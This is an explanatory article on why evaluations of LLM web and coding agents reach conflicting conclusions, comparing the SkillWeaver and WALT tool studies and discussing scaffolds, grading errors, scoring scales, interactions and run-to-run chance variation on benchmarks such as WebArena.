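# Why evaluations of LLM agents reach conflicting conclusions

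## What an agent evaluation measures, and when two conclusions conflict

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text. An LLM agent is a model run in a loop, where it takes an action, receives the result and acts again until it signals that it has finished or runs out of steps. People use agents to operate websites, write software and do office work. Researchers evaluate agents by giving them a fixed set of tasks and counting the successes. They use these counts to decide, for example, which model makes the best agent, or whether giving agents ready-made functions for common operations improves their results.

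The answers often disagree. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the study of SkillWeaver, a system for web agents, concluded that such functions help weaker models more, while the study of another system, WALT, reported the opposite. Knowing what an evaluation's final score measures helps explain how this can happen.

### One web task, step by step

Prabhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *WALT*, illustrate web agents with a small errand: find the cheapest blue kayak on a classifieds site. Suppose the agent must also return the address of the listing. With ordinary browser actions only, a run might go like this:

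1. The home page reaches the model as a text outline and a screenshot, with a number on every element the agent can use. The search box is number 5. The model writes an action: type "kayak" into element 5 and press Enter.
2. It opens the category menu.
3. It picks "Boats".
4. It opens the sorting menu.
5. It picks "lowest price first".
6. It looks at the photographs in the results, sees no blue kayak, and scrolls down.
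7. It clicks on the first blue one.
8. It scrolls through the listing to make sure that the seller is offering a kayak and not just a paddle.
9. It stops and gives the address as its answer.

The language model that makes these choices is the agent's *backbone model*. The software around it is the *scaffold*, which many papers call a harness. The scaffold converts the page into a form the model can read, lists the available actions, turns the model's text into a click, and keeps the history of the run.

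A *tool* is a function that does in one step what would otherwise take several basic actions. In an example from Prabhu and colleagues, the agent calls `search(query='blue kayak', category='Boats', sort_by='price')`. Code behind the call can build a web address that contains the search words, category and sort order, so the site returns the sorted list at once. Prabhu and colleagues compare this single call with eight or more interface steps. In the run above, the call replaces the first five steps, and the agent still has to look at the pictures and answer.

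Why this might help is easy to see with invented numbers. If each step goes right 95% of the time, and one slip ruins the run, nine steps succeed with probability 0.95⁹, or 63%. Five steps succeed with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. (Real agents sometimes recover from a slip, so this is crude.)

The same tool can also make an agent perform worse. Suppose the seller of the cheapest blue kayak wrote only "kayak, good condition", and the colour shows only in the photograph. A text search for "blue kayak" may miss that listing, and an agent that relies on the search returns a more expensive one. A strong backbone model might search again with fewer words while a weak one might not, so the value of a tool depends partly on which model calls it.

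An evaluation's result also depends on the *tool source*, meaning who wrote the tools. This can be human developers or a particular language model that explored the site beforehand. A *framework*, such as SkillWeaver or WALT, is a published package containing a scaffold and its own tool library.

### WebArena and VisualWebArena

Live websites change from week to week, and many of them block bots. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by hosting its own copies of a shopping site, a Reddit-like forum, the code-hosting platform GitLab, the administration pages of an online store, and a map. The copies are filled with data from real sites. The benchmark's 812 tasks were written from 241 templates, and tasks from the same template can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, one template yields both "Fork metaseq", which means copying a single code repository, and "Fork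 all repos from Facebook".

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) added 910 tasks that require the agent to understand images. The tasks run on the shop, the forum and a new Classifieds site with 65,955 listings. Errands like the kayak one belong on the Classifieds site.

A script grades each run. For a question with a text answer, it compares the agent's answer with a reference answer: the two must match exactly, or the answer must contain certain words, or a language model judges whether the meanings agree. For a task that changes something, the script inspects the site afterwards, for instance to see whether the newest post sits in the right forum and contains the requested words. For the kayak it can simply compare addresses. The result $y_i$ of task $i$ is 1 or 0, with no credit for getting eight steps right out of nine, and the score is the success rate over $n$ tasks:

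$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

On VisualWebArena one task is worth 0.11 percentage points.

Grading errors can make success rates inaccurate. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports a human review of all 165 tasks in a smaller version of WebArena. Its central point is that a success rate depends on both whether the agent completed the task and whether the checker marked it as completed. The reviewers found a consistent gap between measured and observed performance. An earlier review in *WebChoreArena* (2025) covered 684 WebArena tasks, including 229 that three different agents had all failed. About 134 of those 229, or about a fifth of the 684, had a faulty task description, reference answer or check. These faults limit the score an agent can reach, however capable it is. They can also distort comparisons, because a check that accepts only one phrasing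 penalises models that phrase the answer differently.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified, a repaired release of WebArena with audited tasks and answers and deterministic checks. WebArena-Verified is the better test, but scores on it and scores on the original come from different tests, even if papers call both "WebArena".

### What a score belongs to

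*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), the current successor to WebArena, tests agents on 300 tasks across 20 web applications. Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 share the best score, 62.3%. Codex and Claude Code are commercial scaffolds, sold by OpenAI and Anthropic. With the benchmark's generic agent, the best score is 30.3%, which both Gemini 3.1 Pro omni and Gemma4 31B reach. Both the model and the scaffold differ between the two pairs of results, so the four scores don't show how much of the 32-point gap is due to either one.

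*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers outside the model that affect its score: the settings and interface through which the model runs, the prompt and planning procedure, the memory of earlier steps, the handling of tool calls, and the environment. For example, if a model writes a tool call with a stray comma, a strict scaffold records a failure, while a permissive one repairs the call and continues.

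The limit on actions also affects the result. WebArena's original agents could take at most 30 actions per task. Under that limit, an agent cannot finish a job that takes 35 clicks, but it could with a tool that replaces ten of them. With a limit of 60, the same tool may no longer give an advantage on that job.

So a success rate is a function of at least five things: the model $m$, the scaffold $s$, the tools $u$, the tasks $T$ and the budget $B$. The gain from tools is a difference between two *arms*, or conditions, of an experiment:

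$$\Delta(m,s,u,T,B) = p(m,s,u,T,B) - p(m,s,\text{no tools},T,B)$$

Published conclusions usually mention only one of the five, as in "tools help" or "this model is the better agent". Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to hold everything except the model fixed when comparing models, and to treat "which product works best?" as a separate question. They recommend using an existing general-purpose scaffold, such as the software package smolagents, for every model. This advice seems right, but which model comes out ahead may still depend on the scaffold chosen.

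### Three kinds of conflict

Two conclusions can disagree about the direction of an effect. Koh and colleagues tried drawing a numbered box around every usable element in the screenshot. Success on VisualWebArena rose from 15.05% to 16.37% with GPT-4V as the backbone model, but fell from 6.04% to 5.71% with Gemini-Pro. Two papers that each tested only one of these models could have reached opposite conclusions about whether marking elements helps. The Gemini-Pro decrease amounts to only three tasks out of 910, though, so this conflict may be due to chance alone.

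Two conclusions can agree on the direction of an effect but disagree about its size. Koh and colleagues also gave text-only agents automatic captions for the images on each page. GPT-4's score rose 5.5 percentage points, from 7.25% to 12.75%, and Gemini-Pro's rose 1.65 points, from 2.20% to 3.85%. The stronger model gained more than three times as many points, but the relative gains were nearly the same, at 76% and 75%. Much of the apparent disagreement about which models benefit more is of this kind, and it disappears once both sides use the same measure.

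Evaluations can also disagree about how models rank. Lou and colleagues ran the same models in several frameworks. On WebArena, without any tools, GPT-5-mini beat Grok-4.1 by 46.2% to 44.5% in WALT's scaffold but lost to it by 26.0% to 32.8% in SkillWeaver's. The 1.7-point lead in WALT's scaffold could be luck, but the 6.8-point lead in SkillWeaver's is harder to attribute to luck.

### Contradictions and interactions

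Two results contradict each other only if they estimate the same quantity, which statisticians call the *estimand*. In an agent evaluation, the estimand is the gain for a stated model, scaffold, set of tools, set of tasks and budget. Two teams that measure different estimands can get different answers and both be right. If they measure the same estimand and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, at least one team has made a mistake.

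In a hypothetical example, two teams test a weak model and a strong model on the same tasks, with the same scaffold and budget, but the first team takes its tools from source A and the second from source B.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 20% | 40% |
| Tools from source A | 28% (+8 points) | 42% (+2 points) |
| Tools from source B | 21% (+1 point) | 46% (+6 points) |

The first team sees only the row for source A and concludes that tools help weak models most, while the second sees only the row for source B and concludes that tools help strong models most. The numbers are correct and neither team made an experimental error, but each draws a conclusion about all tools from evidence about one source. Source A might supply simple shortcuts for things the strong model already did well, while source B might supply complicated functions that the weak model fills in wrongly.

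This is an *interaction*: the size or direction of an effect depends on another factor. One can put a number on it by taking the strong model's gain minus the weak model's gain under each source, and then the difference between the two results:

$$(6-1) - (2-8) = 11 \text{ points}$$

Without an interaction, this would be zero. Averaging over the sources would hide the interaction, since the weak model gains 4.5 points on average and the strong model 4. Unlike in the captions example, the interaction remains in relative terms, because source A is better for the weak model and source B for the strong one on any scale.

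Real agents show interactions too. The original WebArena prompt contained a line telling the agent to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible. Zhou and colleagues ran two models with and without that line. Their published rates imply that 36 of the 812 tasks really were impossible, and they convert into the following numbers of solved tasks:

| Tasks solved | GPT-4, with the line | GPT-4, without | GPT-3.5, with the line | GPT-3.5, without |
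|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible tasks (776) | 67 | 101 | 50 | 47 |
| Impossible tasks (36) | 28 | 16 | 21 | 3 |
| All tasks (812) | 95 | 117 | 71 | 50 |

With the line in place, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Without it, GPT-4 got 34 more possible tasks right and 12 fewer impossible ones, so its success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%. GPT-3.5 gained nothing on the possible tasks and got 18 fewer impossible ones right, so its rate fell from 8.75% to 6.16%. Whether to remove the line therefore depends on the model. Even under the proposal to fix one scaffold for every model, the size of GPT-4's lead would depend on the prompt chosen: 24 tasks with the line and 67 without it.

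Any two experiments differ in some way, so finding a difference between them is not enough to explain why their conclusions conflict. Showing that a particular difference is responsible takes an experiment that varies it and holds everything else fixed. For the invented example, that means testing each model with each tool source, which is a *crossed design*. Even if both narrow results hold up, the two general claims do not. If source B reverses the pattern, "tools help weak models most" is false as a general claim about tools.

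Lou and colleagues trace the disagreements about web tools to three causes. The first is limited scale. With few tasks, models or runs, chance alone can create an effect or flip its sign. The second is reliance on a single tool source, or on backbone models from a single family, which prevents a study from detecting interactions between tool sources and model families. The third is non-comparable settings, where scaffolds, budgets or software versions differ so much that two numbers with the same name measure different things.

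## Two studies of web tools that reached opposite conclusions

Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) claimed in *SkillWeaver* that tools help weaker agents most. Prabhu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in tests of WALT published six months later. Both teams had a language model explore websites in advance and write tools for them, then compared agents with and without those tools.

### How SkillWeaver makes its tools

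SkillWeaver builds a tool library for one website at a time, in three stages that it repeats:

1. GPT-4o proposes a shortcut. It sees a screenshot of the page and its accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the buttons, links and fields. It also sees a list of its earlier proposals, because the prompt asks for something new. The model rates each idea's usefulness from 1 to 5, estimates how many clicks and typing actions it would take, and picks the idea with the highest sum.
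2. The agent practises the shortcut with ordinary browser actions. A language model reads the log, looks at the final screenshot and judges whether the attempt worked. If it did, a model rewrites the recorded actions as a Python function with named inputs.
3. The system tests the function. If the function needs inputs, a language model makes some up. When a test fails, the model revises the code.

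The sum in the first stage favours long procedures, since a shortcut that replaces twelve clicks outscores an equally useful one that replaces four.

One of the resulting tools looks up pills on Drugs.com by their imprint and, optionally, their colour and shape. It opens the right page, accepts the terms, fills in the form and clicks "Search". In an early version the click failed because several buttons matched that name, so the model wrote a more specific reference to the button and noted the problem in the tool's description.

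Each site gets 160 rounds, where a round is either an attempt at a new shortcut or a test of an existing tool. Later tools can call earlier ones. GPT-4o produced the recorded actions, but Lou and colleagues found that another OpenAI model, o3-mini, handled later stages of construction.

### What Zheng and colleagues measured

The main test used the 764 WebArena tasks that each involve only one of the benchmark's five sites. The agent had at most ten steps per task. Zheng and colleagues call this WebArena's default, although the benchmark's original agents could take up to 30 actions. Steps and actions also differ, because a SkillWeaver step is a short piece of Python code that can click and type several times.

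For the weaker agent, they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini and changed nothing else. Both models used the tools made with GPT-4o.

| Site | GPT-4o, without → with tools | Gain in points | GPT-4o-mini, without → with tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 17.8% → 22.2% | 4.4 | 6.1% → 8.9% | 2.8 |
| Map | 27.5% → 33.9% | 6.4 | 10.3% → 16.7% | 6.4 |
| Shop | 19.8% → 27.2% | 7.4 | 11.8% → 17.1% | 5.3 |
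| Shop administration | 18.7% → 25.8% | 7.1 | 3.3% → 7.7% | 4.4 |
| Forum | 37.7% → 50.0% | 12.3 | 18.9% → 26.4% | 7.5 |
| All five | 22.6% → 29.8% | 7.2 | 9.2% → 14.1% | 4.9 |

Zheng and colleagues looked at relative gains, which ranged across sites from 23% to 38% for GPT-4o and from 40% to 133% for GPT-4o-mini. They concluded that tools can pass a strong model's knowledge on to a weaker one. The 133% gain comes from the shop administration pages, where GPT-4o-mini went from solving about 6 of 182 tasks to about 14.

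SkillWeaver gives two averages for GPT-4o-mini's relative gain on WebArena, 45% in the results table and 54.3% in the abstract. The 45% looks like a mistake, because the table's rounded averages give 53%, and converting the site scores back into task counts gives a rise from 70 completed tasks to 108, or 54.3%. The text also gives GPT-4o's average relative gain on WebArena as 39.8%, but that figure comes from a separate test on four live websites. The correct figure is 31.8%, a rise from 173 completed tasks to 228.

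The paper also contains a reason to expect the opposite result. Zheng and colleagues observed that models often fail to find the right tool or enter the wrong inputs, and that these failures are worse for GPT-4o-mini. For example, an agent looking for recipes for gluten-free chocolate chip cookies without nuts chose a suitable search tool but entered "chocolate chip, -nuts", and the search returned nothing. If weaker models misuse tools more often, stronger models should gain more from the same library. Which effect is larger here depends on how one measures the gain.

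### How WALT makes its tools

Prabhu and colleagues criticise systems like SkillWeaver for having agents guess which shortcuts might be useful. WALT instead starts from functions the site's designers already built, such as search, filters, comment forms and pages for editing a listing.

An agent first explores the main sections of the site, opening menus and trying out controls. It then proposes a list of tools, each with a starting page, the controls involved and a goal. For each proposal, a browser agent demonstrates the function while the system records its actions. A second agent turns the recording into a script, which can contain four kinds of step: opening an address, reading content from the page, clicking or typing, and giving a language model a small task. It then looks for sequences of clicks that a single web address can replace, as in the kayak search. It also lists the inputs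 the tool accepts, such as the exact options in a dropdown menu.

Finally, a fresh browser agent runs the tool on test inputs. Prabhu and colleagues describe the aim as minimising, for each tool $u$,

$$\text{FailRate}(u) + \text{StepCount}(u) + \text{AgenticRatio}(u)$$

FailRate is the share of tests that the tool fails, StepCount is the number of basic operations the tool performs, and AgenticRatio is the share of its steps that need a language model. In practice, the system revises a tool until it passes its tests or runs out of attempts, and agents get only the tools that pass. Most tools passed on the first attempt, but a few, such as the one for commenting on a GitLab issue, needed up to four.

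This produced nine tools for the Classifieds site of VisualWebArena, only three of which contain a step that needs a language model. Agents called the search tool 262 times during the evaluation, and it almost always ran successfully.

### What Prabhu and colleagues measured

WALT's claim about stronger models comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one part of a system at a time, on the 234 Classifieds tasks. Prabhu and colleagues changed the model that carries out the browser actions and ran each model with and without the nine tools. They switched off two other parts of WALT for these runs: a page reader that combines text with images, and a separate model that checks whether the task is finished. This was a good choice because it means the gains come from the tools alone.

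| Model | Success without → with tools | Average steps without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.9% → 36.4% | 7.6 → 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% → 55.3% | 10.5 → 8.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.5% → 61.5% | 8.9 → 6.5 |

The better a model did without tools, the more it gained from them. Prabhu and colleagues explain this by saying that better reasoning helps a model to choose and combine tools. (Their table gives GPT-4.1's relative change as −4.3%, but its score rose, so the sign is wrong.)

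The gains amount to roughly 4, 6 and 9 tasks out of 234, so the pattern depends on a difference of about six tasks, which chance could have produced. In another run of the ablation, GPT-5-mini used tools that the researchers had demonstrated by hand, and its score rose to 66.0%, a gain of 8.5 points instead of 4.0. Changing who demonstrated the tools therefore made a bigger difference (4.5 points) than changing the model from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5-mini (2.5 points).

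### The same results on three scales

Both teams reported relative gains, so the conflict is not due to one team using percentages and the other using points. But converting the results to other scales changes how they compare.

A third common scale uses *log-odds*. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

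$$L(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gain from tools is then $L(p_\text{tools}) - L(p_\text{no tools})$. For GPT-4o in SkillWeaver, the odds rose from $0.226/0.774 = 0.292$ to $0.298/0.702 = 0.425$. That is a factor of 1.45, so the gain is $\ln 1.45 = 0.37$. For GPT-4o-mini, the odds rose by a factor of 1.62, a gain of 0.48.

| Study and model | Without → with tools | Percentage points | Relative gain | Log-odds |
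|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWeaver, GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% → 14.1% | 4.9 | 53% | 0.48 |
| SkillWeaver, GPT-4o | 22.6% → 29.8% | 7.2 | 32% | 0.37 |
| WALT, GPT-4.1 | 34.9% → 36.4% | 1.5 | 4% | 0.07 |
| WALT, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% → 55.3% | 2.7 | 5% | 0.11 |
| WALT, GPT-5-mini | 57.5% → 61.5% | 4.0 | 7% | 0.17 |

In both studies, the stronger model gained more percentage points. GPT-4o gained at least as many points as GPT-4o-mini on every WebArena site. In WALT, the stronger model also gained more in relative terms and in log-odds, but in SkillWeaver the weaker model gained more on those two scales.

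The scales can rank the models' gains differently because the models start from different success rates. If both models started at 20%, the one that ended higher would have the larger gain on every scale. When the starting points differ, which gains count as equal depends on the scale.

A gain in percentage points is the number of extra tasks solved per hundred, which is what matters to someone who wants to know how many more tasks will get done. But a model that already solves 97% of tasks can gain at most 3 points, however good the tools are.

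The same absolute improvement is a larger relative gain for a model that starts with a lower success rate. Relative comparisons also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. In SkillWeaver, GPT-4o's failure rate fell from 77.4% to 70.2%, a relative reduction of 9%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 90.8% to 85.9%, a relative reduction of 5%. So in the same runs, the weaker model had the larger relative increase in successes, although the stronger model had the larger relative reduction in failures.

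Log-odds avoid this problem because swapping successes and failures only flips the sign. They also have no ceiling. Statisticians often prefer them for these reasons, but log-odds have their own built-in assumption that going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%, even though the first adds one solved task per hundred and the second adds 17.

Log-odds can also mislead when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose that half the tasks are impossible for every agent, perhaps because their checks are broken, and that a tool adds exactly 1 to each model's log-odds on the other half. A weak model might go from 12% to 27% on the possible tasks and a strong one from 73% to 88%. Over the whole benchmark, the weak model rises from 6% to 13% and the strong one from 37% to 44%. Both gain the same number of percentage points, but the weak model's overall log-odds rise by about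 0.9 and the strong one's by about 0.3, even though the tool had the same effect on both models' log-odds on the possible tasks.

So the right scale depends on the question, and some questions don't specify one. For example, whether SkillWeaver's tools help the weaker model catch up depends on how the gap is measured. The gap between the two models grew from 13.4 to 15.7 percentage points, but GPT-4o went from solving 2.5 times as many tasks as GPT-4o-mini to solving 2.1 times as many. Papers should report the success rates of both arms for every model, as these two did, so that readers can calculate the gain on whichever scale they need.

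In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of WALT, Prabhu and colleagues add a test on 139 live websites, where 252 tools improved the success rate "by 20.5%". That could mean percentage points or a relative increase. A starting rate of 40%, for example, would rise to 60.5% in the first case and 48.2% in the second.

### How a scoring rule can create the pattern

How each task is scored also matters. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with and without skills, which are written instructions that an agent reads and may follow. All eight ran in the same scaffold, OpenHands, on 842 tasks from software, business and other professional fields. Each task has a checklist of typically about eight requirements for the finished work, and a language model judges whether the agent met each one.

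They scored the same runs in two ways. If $r_i$ is 1 when the agent meets requirement $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and there are $k$ requirements, then

$$S^\text{loose} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i \qquad\qquad S^\text{strict} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

Loose scoring gives partial credit. Strict scoring gives 1 if the agent met every requirement and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Loose, without → with skill | Gain in points | Strict, without → with skill | Gain in points | Relative gain (strict) |
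|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.8 → 85.7 | 5.9 | 21.7 → 40.9 | 19.2 | 88% |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.9 → 84.1 | 7.2 | 20.0 → 36.8 | 16.8 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.3 → 81.5 | 6.2 | 15.0 → 28.5 | 13.5 | 90% |
| Hy3 | 73.9 → 80.9 | 7.0 | 14.0 → 27.3 | 13.3 | 95% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.2 → 78.1 | 5.9 | 11.2 → 20.1 | 8.9 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.8 → 79.2 | 7.4 | 8.9 → 18.4 | 9.5 | 107% |
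| Qwen3.5-397B | 66.6 → 71.7 | 5.1 | 5.3 → 13.3 | 8.0 | 149% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.3 → 70.0 | 5.7 | 6.8 → 12.6 | 5.8 | 86% |

Under loose scoring, every model gains between 5 and 7.5 points, and the correlation between a model's gain and its score without skills is 0.45. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.) Under strict scoring, the correlation is 0.95 or 0.97, depending on whether the starting score is loose or strict. Li and colleagues conclude that skills widen the gap between strong and weak models, because strong models are better at turning guidance into work that meets every requirement.

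A simpler mechanism can also produce this pattern. Suppose that a task has eight requirements, that an agent meets each with the same probability $q$, and that the outcomes are independent. The strict score is then $q^8$. If a skill raises a weak model's $q$ from 0.70 to 0.76, its strict score rises from 5.8% to 11.1%, a gain of about 5 points. If the skill raises a strong model's $q$ from 0.85 to 0.91, the strict score rises from 27.2% to 47.0%, a gain of about 20 points. The strong model's strict score rises about four times as much, even though $q$ increases by 0.06 for both models. Real requirements are not independent, so this calculation can't reproduce the measured scores exactly, but it shows that strong models can gain more under strict scoring without being better at using skills.

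Relative gains under strict scoring range from 79% to 149%, and they also show no advantage for the stronger models. When gains are measured in log-odds, their correlation with the strict starting score drops to about 0.15. Skills nearly double the gap between Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, from 14.9 to 28.3 points, but Opus completes 3.2 times as many tasks as Haiku with or without them. Opus's 19-point gain is valuable to users who can only accept work that meets every requirement, but it isn't good evidence that Opus makes better use of skills.

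Even the choice of judge can change which agent has the larger relative gain. Li and colleagues had a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rescore the runs of three agents on 50 tasks. With the original judge, GPT-5.5, the strict scores rose from 28% to 52% for Opus 4.8 and from 16% to 20% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, so Opus had the larger relative gain. With Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, Gemini had the larger relative gain, rising from 2% to 8% while Opus rose from 12% to 30%. These relative gains are very unstable, however, because 2% of 50 tasks is a single task.

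WebArena and VisualWebArena also use a strict scoring rule, so the same mechanism could affect both web studies. Neither study reports partial credit, so readers can't tell from the published success rates how much it affected the results.

### Everything that differed between the web studies

Suppose that one settles on relative gains, where SkillWeaver and WALT do disagree. The next step would be to ask what caused the disagreement, and there are many candidates:

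| | SkillWeaver | WALT |
|---|---|---|
| Tool maker | GPT-4o, with o3-mini in later stages | Probably GPT-5-mini |
| Tool type | Python functions that replay browser actions | Scripts for the site's own functions, often through a web address |
| Tools per WebArena site | 88 on average | 8 on average (9 on Classifieds) |
| Models compared | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini |
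| Success without tools | 9.2% to 22.6% | 34.9% to 57.5% |
| Tasks | 764 WebArena tasks on five sites | 234 VisualWebArena tasks on one site |
| What the agent sees | Accessibility tree and screenshot | List of page elements and screenshot with numbered boxes |
| How the agent acts | Writes Python code | Picks from a set of browser actions |
| Step limit | 10 | 30 |
| Measure behind the claim | Relative gain, by site and on average | Relative gain on one site |

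It is uncertain which model made the tools in WALT. Lou and colleagues didn't find this stated in the paper or the code, and inferred from a default setting that it was GPT-5-mini. The sample code in the software package that Prabhu and colleagues released also uses GPT-5-mini to discover tools. If GPT-5-mini did make the tools, the model that gained most in WALT was using its own tools, and it might have gained most for that reason rather than because of its strength.

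Differences in other rows are equally plausible explanations. SkillWeaver's limit of ten steps may have made step-saving tools especially valuable to a weak model that wastes steps. WALT allowed 30 steps and its agents averaged 8 to 11 without tools, so saving steps would rarely have decided whether they succeeded. The models' range of ability might also explain the results. WALT's weakest model started well above SkillWeaver's strongest, so tools might help very weak models a lot, middling ones little and strong ones somewhat more. But the tasks differ too, so a model that solves 35% of Classifieds tasks isn't necessarily stronger than one that solves 23% of WebArena tasks.

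The experiments behind SkillWeaver's claim about GPT-4o's tools and WALT's claim about its nine Classifieds tools have no model, task or tool in common, so neither paper's results can refute the other's claim. Prabhu and colleagues compare the frameworks directly on WebArena, where they list 50.1% for WALT and 29.8% for SkillWeaver. But the WALT agent used GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini with 30 steps, while Zheng and colleagues got the SkillWeaver score using GPT-4o with ten. Lou and colleagues later ran both frameworks with the same models on the same tasks.

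## Chance variation, paired comparisons and what they show

Before asking which of the many differences between SkillWeaver and WALT explains their opposite conclusions, it makes sense to check whether chance alone could.

### Two sources of chance

Chance affects a score through both the choice of tasks and the individual runs. WALT's test used 234 Classifieds tasks, and an agent would have scored a little higher or lower on 234 others that were just as suitable. The same agent can also complete a task in one run and fail it in the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

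Suppose that an agent solves task $i$ with probability $x_i$. The variance of the results $y_i$, each of them 1 or 0, then has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(y) = \text{Var}(x) + \text{E}[x(1-x)]$$

Var(x) measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent. The other term is the run-to-run variation, averaged over the tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these two parts data noise and prediction noise. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the tasks contribute a variance of 1/12 and the runs contribute twice as much, 1/6.

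When results can only be 1 or 0, the two parts always add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average success rate. This gives the *standard error* of a success rate over $n$ tasks, which is the typical size of its chance error:

$$\text{SE}(\hat{p}) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Without tools, GPT-5-mini solved 57.5% of the Classifieds tasks, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, to each side.

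Benchmarks differ a lot in how much of the variance in results comes from differences between questions and how much comes from variation between runs. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), agents attempted each question 64 times. Differences between questions accounted for about 70% of the variance on FRAMES, a test of looking up and combining facts, but only 30% with GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA, a test for general assistants.

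### How much identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two settings of the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the average, was about 1.5 points in the median configuration.

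Half of these runs used a temperature of zero, at which a model should always choose the most likely next word. The variation persisted because rounding and the way servers group requests can still change the choice when two words are almost equally likely. In one pair of runs at this temperature, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens (pieces of words). One run then set out to search for a particular class, which led to a patch in the wrong place. The other set out to check the source code more generally, which led to a correct fix.

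Web agents' scores also vary between repeated runs. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5-mini agent three times on WebArena and VisualWebArena. On the same 234 Classifieds tasks that Prabhu and colleagues used, the best and worst runs differed by 2.1 points, or five tasks, which is more than the 1.5 points GPT-4.1 gained from WALT's tools. On the 180 GitLab tasks, the gap was 4.4 points, or eight tasks. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) found standard deviations of 0.5 to 4.8 points over three runs on individual WebArena sites. In *PersonaTrail* (2026), which tests agents on live websites at a temperature of zero, the standard deviations were no more than 1.4 points.

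If a language model grades the runs, the grading adds some variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) separates this from variation in the agent's runs. Complete reruns of the agent gave standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Regrading a fixed set of runs three times gave 0.95 and 0.79, so regrading changed the scores about as much as rerunning the agents did.

An agent's overall score can stay nearly the same across repeated runs even when many results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of a coding agent under identical conditions, in which half of the test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. The gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so the overall scores had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

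Other agents are much more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) includes five runs of GPT-6 Astra, a current OpenAI model, on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran a coding agent with the small model Gemma 4 E4B eight times on 128 tasks. Here is how the tasks divide in the four sets of runs:

| Agent and tasks | Identical runs | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
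|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 desktop tasks (*cua-speedrun*) | 5 | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini, 812 WebArena tasks (Ye and colleagues) | 3 | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, 128 coding tasks (Nguyen) | 8 | 8% | 27% | 65% |
| GLM-5.1, 32 coding scenarios (*AgentLens*) | 5 | 47% | 50% | 3% |

A task is more likely to land in the "sometimes" column when an agent attempts it more times, so rows with different numbers of runs aren't strictly comparable. This doesn't explain the large difference between GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.1, because both ran five times. Only tasks that an agent sometimes solves contribute run-to-run variation, and a task contributes most when the agent solves it half the time. This pattern appears in *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark for scientific discovery, where the variance between repeated attempts was 0.054 for two agents that solved about a fifth of the tasks and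 0.125 for two that solved about half.

Someone who evaluates agents on a single task of their own can average only over repeated runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six scaffold-model pairings 52 times and measured quality by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the six averages. A team comparing two pairings with three runs each would have put the worse one ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

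### The standard error of a gain

Both of the success rates behind a gain from tools contain chance errors. If the arms ran on different sets of tasks, the errors would be independent and their variances would add:

$$\text{SE}_\text{unpaired} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

For GPT-5-mini, which went from 57.5% to 61.5%, this gives 4.5 points, more than the gain itself.

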